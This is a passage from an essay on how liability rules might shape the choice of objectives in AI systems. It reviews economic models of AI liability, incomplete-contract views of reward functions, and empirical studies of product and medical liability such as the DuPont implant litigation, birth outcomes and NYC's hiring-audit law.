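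Either assumption can be right for objectives. The hidden part is a hospital manager's reasoning if the manager types a goal into an agent, or a vendor's reasoning if the vendor picked the label for a finished score years ago.

If the court can verify neither party's care, it can divide damages only in fixed shares, and no split leads both parties to take care in the one-hospital example. The court could instead make each party pay the full $1,000,000, and both would then take care. Half the total would go to the patient and half to the state. Shavell has proposed paying damages to the state for accidents between self-driving cars. But defendants who owe twice the harm have a strong reason to settle privately with the victim before the state finds out.

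*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI that acts as the doctor and courts that can use only what is in the medical record. If the record separates the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease, liability for the AI's errors can produce the right amount of care. If the record is too coarse, perhaps no liability rule can. Chan adds that developers can design the record on which their own liability will later depend. A firm could, for example, log everything a hospital's staff typed but keep no record of why it chose the label.

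*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using an agent's full interaction log to separate the user's objective from the means the agent chose. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange networking at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper treats the sponsorship as a means the agent selected, so the user's liability depends on whether they controlled or knowingly approved it. This test is workable when an agent goes too far in pursuing an objective, but it helps less when the objective itself did the harm, as with a ranking by predicted cost.

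### What recent models of AI liability find

Economists have adapted the standard model to AI in several ways, and their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the user can see.

In the 2025 model by Obidzinski and Oytana, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI and sells its predictions to a user, such as a doctor. The prediction might be that a patient has cancer. The doctor then decides how much effort to put into finding out whether intensive treatment would help this patient. She increases her effort until a little more of it would cost her more than

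α(1 − q)(1 − v)c

where α is her share of the liability, q is how accurate she believes the AI to be, v is the probability that treatment would help if the prediction is right, and c is the loss from treating someone on a wrong prediction. If she bears all the liability and judges the accuracy correctly, this expression equals the benefit of her effort to society. She will also pay more for an accurate AI because it reduces her damages, which rewards the manufacturer for improving it. Full liability for the user is therefore the best rule in this case.

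The conclusion changes if users trust the AI too much. If the true accuracy is 90% and the doctor believes it is 95%, she sees half as much value in extra effort. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer can then help, but it can also make her even less careful. The net effect depends on how her beliefs respond to real improvements. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that both parties can pay and that the manufacturer is a monopolist.

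De Chiara and colleagues studied experts such as doctors, lawyers and architects who rely on generative AI, which sometimes produces plausible falsehoods. The expert can pay to check an output, but the check catches only some errors. The expert also can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. If only the expert is liable, the developer invests nothing, because nobody would pay more for an improvement they can't observe. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert no longer checks the right amount.

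Expert liability can therefore be the better rule only when it leads experts to check and their checks are worth the cost. Once the technology is accurate enough that experts wouldn't check under either rule, developer liability is better. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) also finds that the best rule changes as AI improves, but that better AI doesn't always justify lighter liability.

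De Chiara and colleagues also tried a rule that shifts liability to the developer only if the expert has checked the output. It produced more checking than the other rules, some of it only to escape liability. When they let experts observe the AI's accuracy, they concluded, much as Obidzinski and Oytana did, that the expert should be liable. The disagreement between the two papers is thus largely about whether buyers can judge what they are buying. A hospital could easily judge how well the cost score predicted cost, but not how well it identified need, so the assumption that quality is hidden seems more accurate for specification errors.

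Stricter liability for manufacturers can also slow the spread of useful AI. A numerical example in Obidzinski and Oytana's 2024 paper compares two versions of a system that sometimes needs human help. Society does better with the version that needs less help, but a manufacturer that owes no damages earns 11 from the worse version and 7 from the better one. If it must pay for all the harm, it loses 1 on the worse version and earns 1 on the better one, so it builds the better one. It can then increase its profit to 2 by raising the price, which drives away the quarter of users who don't understand the risk of their own inattention.

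In practice, the law may not determine how liability is shared. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models a platform that decides how much liability its doctors bear. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a provider that sells a language model to competing businesses. The provider invests in safety even when it isn't liable, because its customers will pay higher fees for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Making the provider liable changes little, since the fees adjust.

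### Whether any model includes the choice of objective

In these models, the parties invest in accuracy, autonomy, training data or supervision, but no one chooses what the system should predict or maximise. That target is always assumed to be the right one.

The doctor's effort in Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model comes closest to care over an objective, because she finds out what an outcome is worth. But she does this one patient at a time, after the AI has made its prediction, and a fixed rule determines how her findings affect the decision. She can't conclude that the AI should have predicted something else.

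In the model in *AI Bias Liability*, a firm chooses between design criteria. As a doctor's liability for errors that fall mainly on a disadvantaged group increases, the firm eventually invests more in reducing the disparity or switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups. Even the equal-accuracy criterion would not have ruled out the cost score, which predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients.

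Leaving out the objective can reverse the recommendations drawn from an economic model. Tsoy assumes that more safety data can only help, which is sensible if the developer is training the system on the right objective. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that giving a predictive model more information can make it worse at finding sick patients if it is predicting the wrong thing.

Suppose, in a variation on the worked example, that the firm can spend $10,000 on a stronger predictor. With the right target, this reduces expected harm from $100,000 to $50,000. With the wrong target, the system gets better at selecting the wrong patients, and expected harm rises to $150,000. The spending then benefits society only if the chance of a wrong target is below 40%, but a liable firm that felt sure of its target would spend the money anyway. The stronger predictor also makes the hospital's review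 more valuable, whereas the firm's test in the original example made it less valuable. A rule that encourages accuracy without also encouraging a review could therefore increase the harm.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists study the choice of objectives in work on contracts and incentive pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied that work to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a contract with a reward function, the formula an AI system uses to score how good each outcome is. A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, and they argue that nobody can write a complete reward function either.

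Contracts and reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. People can't foresee every situation, and planning for the ones they can foresee takes time and money. Courts can't verify some conditions a contract might mention, just as engineers don't know how to build some goals into a system. People may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to learn more and revise the terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

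One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase. She knows that courts and social custom add implied terms to her contract, and that she would pay for the damage or lose her reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can work out such terms for itself.

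They also draw on research about jobs with several parts. Teachers paid according to test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can be better, even though test scores contain real information. The hospital could apply the same reasoning by using predicted cost only to draw up a long list and letting nurses choose from it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument has consequences for liability rules, though they don't propose one. If gaps are unavoidable, a harmful objective is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Some harm will remain even after reasonable care, like the $25,000 in the worked example, and only strict liability makes the hospital or firm pay for it.

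The comparison also weakens a builder's claim that it did exactly what the customer asked. A mover who broke the vase could not excuse herself by saying that nobody had mentioned it. Nobody could reasonably expect a cost model to infer that a hospital cares about illness, but its builders could have inferred it. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can often infer such things itself. As agents get better at this, it becomes more reasonable to hold their makers responsible when an agent ignores an obvious implied condition, and less reasonable to expect users to spell out every one.

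The worker avoids the vase partly because she would bear the cost of breaking it. An AI system can't bear that cost, so a person or company has to. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests borrowing from American agency law, which can make an employer liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising the person who acts for it. A similar rule could cover the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

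Economic research on incomplete contracts also offers a way to decide who should bear the remaining loss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from the 1980s that when a contract can't cover everything, control of an asset should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect its value. The same rule applied to liability would place the remaining loss on whoever makes the decisions about the target that no contract can specify. For the real cost score, that was the vendor, which chose the label. For a general-purpose agent, it will often be the customer, who can change the goal every day.

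A firm that knows spending understates some patients' needs may deliberately keep quiet because the truth would lower the price or lose the sale. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with terms that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to disclose what it knows to get different ones. A disclosure condition like the one Kretschmer and colleagues proposed would work this way.

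The comparison with contracts is weakest for the patient, who is not a party to the agreement. When a court fills a gap in a contract, it often asks what the two parties would have agreed to if they had thought about it. A hospital under financial pressure and a firm selling a cost model might well have agreed to use predicted cost as the objective, regardless of the effect on sick patients who spend little.

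## Whether liability has changed behaviour in practice

Economic models assume that a party takes more care when it has to pay for harm, but a firm can instead stop selling to customers who might get it sued, and a doctor can order tests that mainly protect the doctor. The best evidence of how liability changes behaviour comes from medicine and accidents, where changes in the law let economists compare people who faced more liability with similar people who faced less.

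### The suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of material from DuPont. Surgeons liked the implants at first, but later found that they broke up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and its patients sued DuPont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses.

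DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from Vitek's implants. DuPont had used disclaimers since the 1950s, telling implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgement.

The Vitek case is the nearest parallel to a builder being sued over someone else's objective. DuPont supplied a general-purpose material, Vitek decided what to do with it, and the patients sued DuPont because Vitek couldn't pay. A company that sells access to a language model would be in a similar position if a start-up built a medical assistant on it and then went bankrupt. The parallel is weaker for a firm that builds hospital rankings, because it knows far more about how customers use its product than DuPont knew about jaw implants.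 Another difference is that Vitek's implants failed physically, whereas the cost score did what its makers intended.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance or other assets to honour them, which tested the buyer's ability to pay rather than the safety of its design.

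Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Implant makers buy 1 − p units at price p, on a scale where 1 is the most that any of them would pay. If each unit brings the supplier expected legal costs of l, its most profitable price is

(1 + l)/2

and it sells (1 − l)/2 units. When l rises from 0 to 0.5, the price goes from 0.50 to 0.75 and sales halve. Once l reaches 1, no price is high enough to make a profit. Legal costs can easily exceed the price of a material when each implant needs only five cents' worth. Leaving was also cheap, because implants brought polymer suppliers only about 0.005% as much revenue as their other markets.

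Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own safety problems might have deterred inventors. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with the other devices.

American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Foreign firms faced the same liability law when they sold in the United States, so the loss of suppliers probably explains the decline better than implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont.

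After DuPont's experience showed that winning in court was not enough protection, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. A supplier could still be liable if its material did not meet the contract's specifications. Like the specification defence, the Act separates a supplier's own failure from its customer's design choice. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the Act's effect.

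Patent counts do not measure injuries. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the value of any injuries that patients avoided. They also note that the two earlier large studies, one of them their own, had found that greater liability went with more research or patenting on average, partly because firms look for safer designs. In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits reduced the number of new devices in the affected category but seemed to make firms develop safer ones.

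Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many customers are small firms that could go bankrupt, and they name AI as a field where this could happen. Developers of general-purpose models seem most likely to withdraw, because they could give up hospital customers and lose little. A firm that sells only hospital rankings can't leave so easily, so liability is more likely to make it test its target or raise its prices.

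### Births after states limited joint and several liability

Most American states have limited joint and several liability, commonly by making a defendant owe the full damages only if it was at least half to blame. Two studies found that such limits made people more careful, even though the limits reduce what some victims can collect.

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied births. An American hospital employs its nurses but often not the doctor who delivers the baby, and it has more money than the doctor. Under the old rule, if a doctor made a mistake and a nurse shared some of the blame, the patient could collect everything from the hospital. Doctors could also end up paying for mistakes by hospital staff. Currie and MacLeod represent a doctor's expected liability roughly as

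λD + (1 − λ)N

where D is the expected damages from the doctor's own mistakes, N is the expected damages from the hospital's, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how closely liability follows responsibility. Limiting joint and several liability raises λ. Suppose that taking more care would reduce D by $1,000. The doctor saves $600 if λ is 0.6 and $900 if it is 0.9.

They tested this with a 10% sample of birth records from 1989 to 2001, in states whose liability laws changed during those years. They allowed for differences between counties and for each state's own trend. After states limited joint and several liability, Caesarean sections fell by about 7% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 13%. The rate of complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, did not change, which makes it less likely that the falls merely reflect a change in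 how staff filled in birth certificates.

Caps on damages for pain and suffering had the opposite effect, raising Caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%, although the result for complications was less robust. A cap reduces liability without moving it to anyone else. Doctors earned about twice as much for a Caesarean as for a normal delivery, so they seem to have performed more unnecessary ones when they had less fear of a lawsuit.

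Currie and MacLeod also used a difference in when legal changes take effect. A new limit on liability applies only to later injuries. But if a court strikes the limit down, the old rule applies even to injuries that happened while the limit was in force, so a doctor who expects such a ruling has a reason to change behaviour early. Preventable complications rose in the year before courts struck down limits on joint and several liability, but did not change in the year before new limits began. This pattern would be hard to explain by a general trend in medicine.

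Iizuka's study of hospital discharge records from 1994 to 2007 also found fewer preventable complications after these reforms, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Neither result proves that doctors became more careful because liability had moved towards them, since birth and discharge records don't show what doctors were thinking. Currie and MacLeod found no effect on newborns' health scores.

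AI liability may therefore do more good when it falls on whoever controls the decision. That favours relative fault over joint and several liability when a hospital insists on predicting cost and its software supplier is richer.

But doctors differ from people who choose objectives. A doctor soon learns whether a delivery went badly, while a hospital may never learn whom its ranking harmed. Insurance covers nearly all claims against doctors, and their premiums don't depend on their individual records, so Currie and MacLeod think doctors mainly fear for their time and reputation. A national database lists every payment to settle a malpractice claim against a doctor, but it doesn't list managers who choose software. A start-up with little money and no reputation to protect might not respond to liability at all.

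### Fewer accidental deaths

In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) looked for the same effect outside medicine. Many injuries have several possible defendants. In 1992, about two-thirds of the product liability suits that ended in state courts in the 75 largest US counties named more than one defendant.

Using death certificates from 1981 to 2004, the researchers compared states before and after they limited joint and several liability. They left out car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Deaths from the remaining causes, such as falls, fires and drowning, fell by 2.8%, or by 3.4% when the researchers accounted for other liability reforms. If every state had adopted the limits, roughly 1,400 to 1,700 fewer people would have died each year.

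The effect was about 2% in the first two years and 4.6% once a limit had been in place for more than five years, as one would expect if people take time to learn about a law. Deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar amount, so better treatment of accident victims doesn't explain the result. Carvell and colleagues found that the benefit went to young children and people over 65, with no significant effect on adults of working age. They suggest that landlords and others may have done more to prevent falls.

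Their explanation is that a rich defendant that can reduce the damages it owes by blaming other people will bring those people into the case. Even someone with no money therefore has a reason to be careful, because they risk having to give evidence. This is plausible, but death certificate data can't confirm it.

The result is also disputed. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, found no significant effect from limits on joint and several liability. Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their decisions to separate out drug overdoses and allow for each state's trend. Both decisions are reasonable, but a finding that depends on them is less secure than the one about births. Rubin and Shepherd also found that some reforms that reduced liability, including product liability reform, were associated with fewer deaths. They argue that lower liability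 costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them.

Another reason not to apply this result directly to objectives is that dividing the damages can lead to too little care when one party's precautions make the other's less valuable, as Carvell and colleagues show. In the earlier worked example, for instance, the hospital's review was worth less once the firm had tested its scores. Neither study weighed the injuries avoided against the compensation that some victims lost.

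### Patients who cannot sue

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied what happens when patients can't sue their doctors. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over negligent care from military doctors on a base. Family members can sue over their own care, and so can anyone in the military health system treated at a civilian hospital. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the economics research organisation that released the study, Frakes and Gruber used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013.

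One study compared active-duty patients treated at military base hospitals, which they could not sue, with those treated off base, where they could. It used family members and retirees to allow for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. It also tracked what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue. Under both methods, hospital spending was around 5% lower for patients who could not sue. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing.

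Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that the patients who couldn't sue had higher rates of death, readmission or other bad outcomes. The published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence on spending "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

A software firm worried about lawsuits might run more tests of how accurately its model predicts cost, without helping patients. A general fear of being sued gives the firm no particular reason to compare the model's scores with patients' diagnoses instead. The law would have to encourage that comparison specifically, for example by treating failure to make it as careless.

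### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make employers test their hiring software directly. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how people of different races and sexes fare. The law is enforced with fines rather than liability, and rejected applicants can't sue under it.

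In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may have no tool that needs an audit, and the researchers call this "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

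An employer could also have commissioned an audit and kept a bad result to itself. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing. Here, liability under one law gives employers a reason to avoid the testing that another law requires. The study couldn't show how many employers reasoned this way.

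The city put the duty on employers partly because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere. But employers usually rent these tools, and they and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data. A hospital trying to examine a supplier's ranking would face the same problem.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. Most of the audits reported no obvious problem, but many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including those applicants could often have changed the result.

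Official enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and found its reviews of employers' compliance inaccurate.

Even perfect compliance would do little about a badly chosen objective, because the audit doesn't measure whether the people who advance would be good at the job. For a tool that selects people, the audit divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. By a common American rule of thumb, a lower ratio suggests discrimination, though the New York law sets no pass mark.

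A New York-style audit of the cost score would have wrongly suggested discrimination against White patients. Black patients were about 12% of the patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues but 17.7% of those the score put forward automatically, so the score selected White patients at only about 0.65 times the rate of Black patients. The bias against Black patients appears only in a comparison of equally ill patients.

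### How the new AI laws could provide a better test

None of these studies recorded what a system was set to predict before and after a change in the law. Most of the AI rules that might affect that choice are also too new to have had much effect.

Some countries, such as Germany, are ready for the EU's product liability directive, while others, such as Austria, are late. Researchers could use this difference to compare hospital software in the two groups, as economists did with American states. But a vendor that sells across Europe might change its product everywhere at once, and the comparison would then miss the directive's effect.

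Public hospitals' tenders might be more revealing, because each hospital decides what to ask for. Researchers could count how many tenders name the variable that a ranking must predict, and how many require the supplier to compare its scores with diagnoses. A faster rise in those numbers where the new liability rules had taken effect would be the first direct sign that liability makes buyers think about the objective. An increase in indemnity clauses alone would look more like what happened with implants, where the remaining suppliers made sure someone else would pay.
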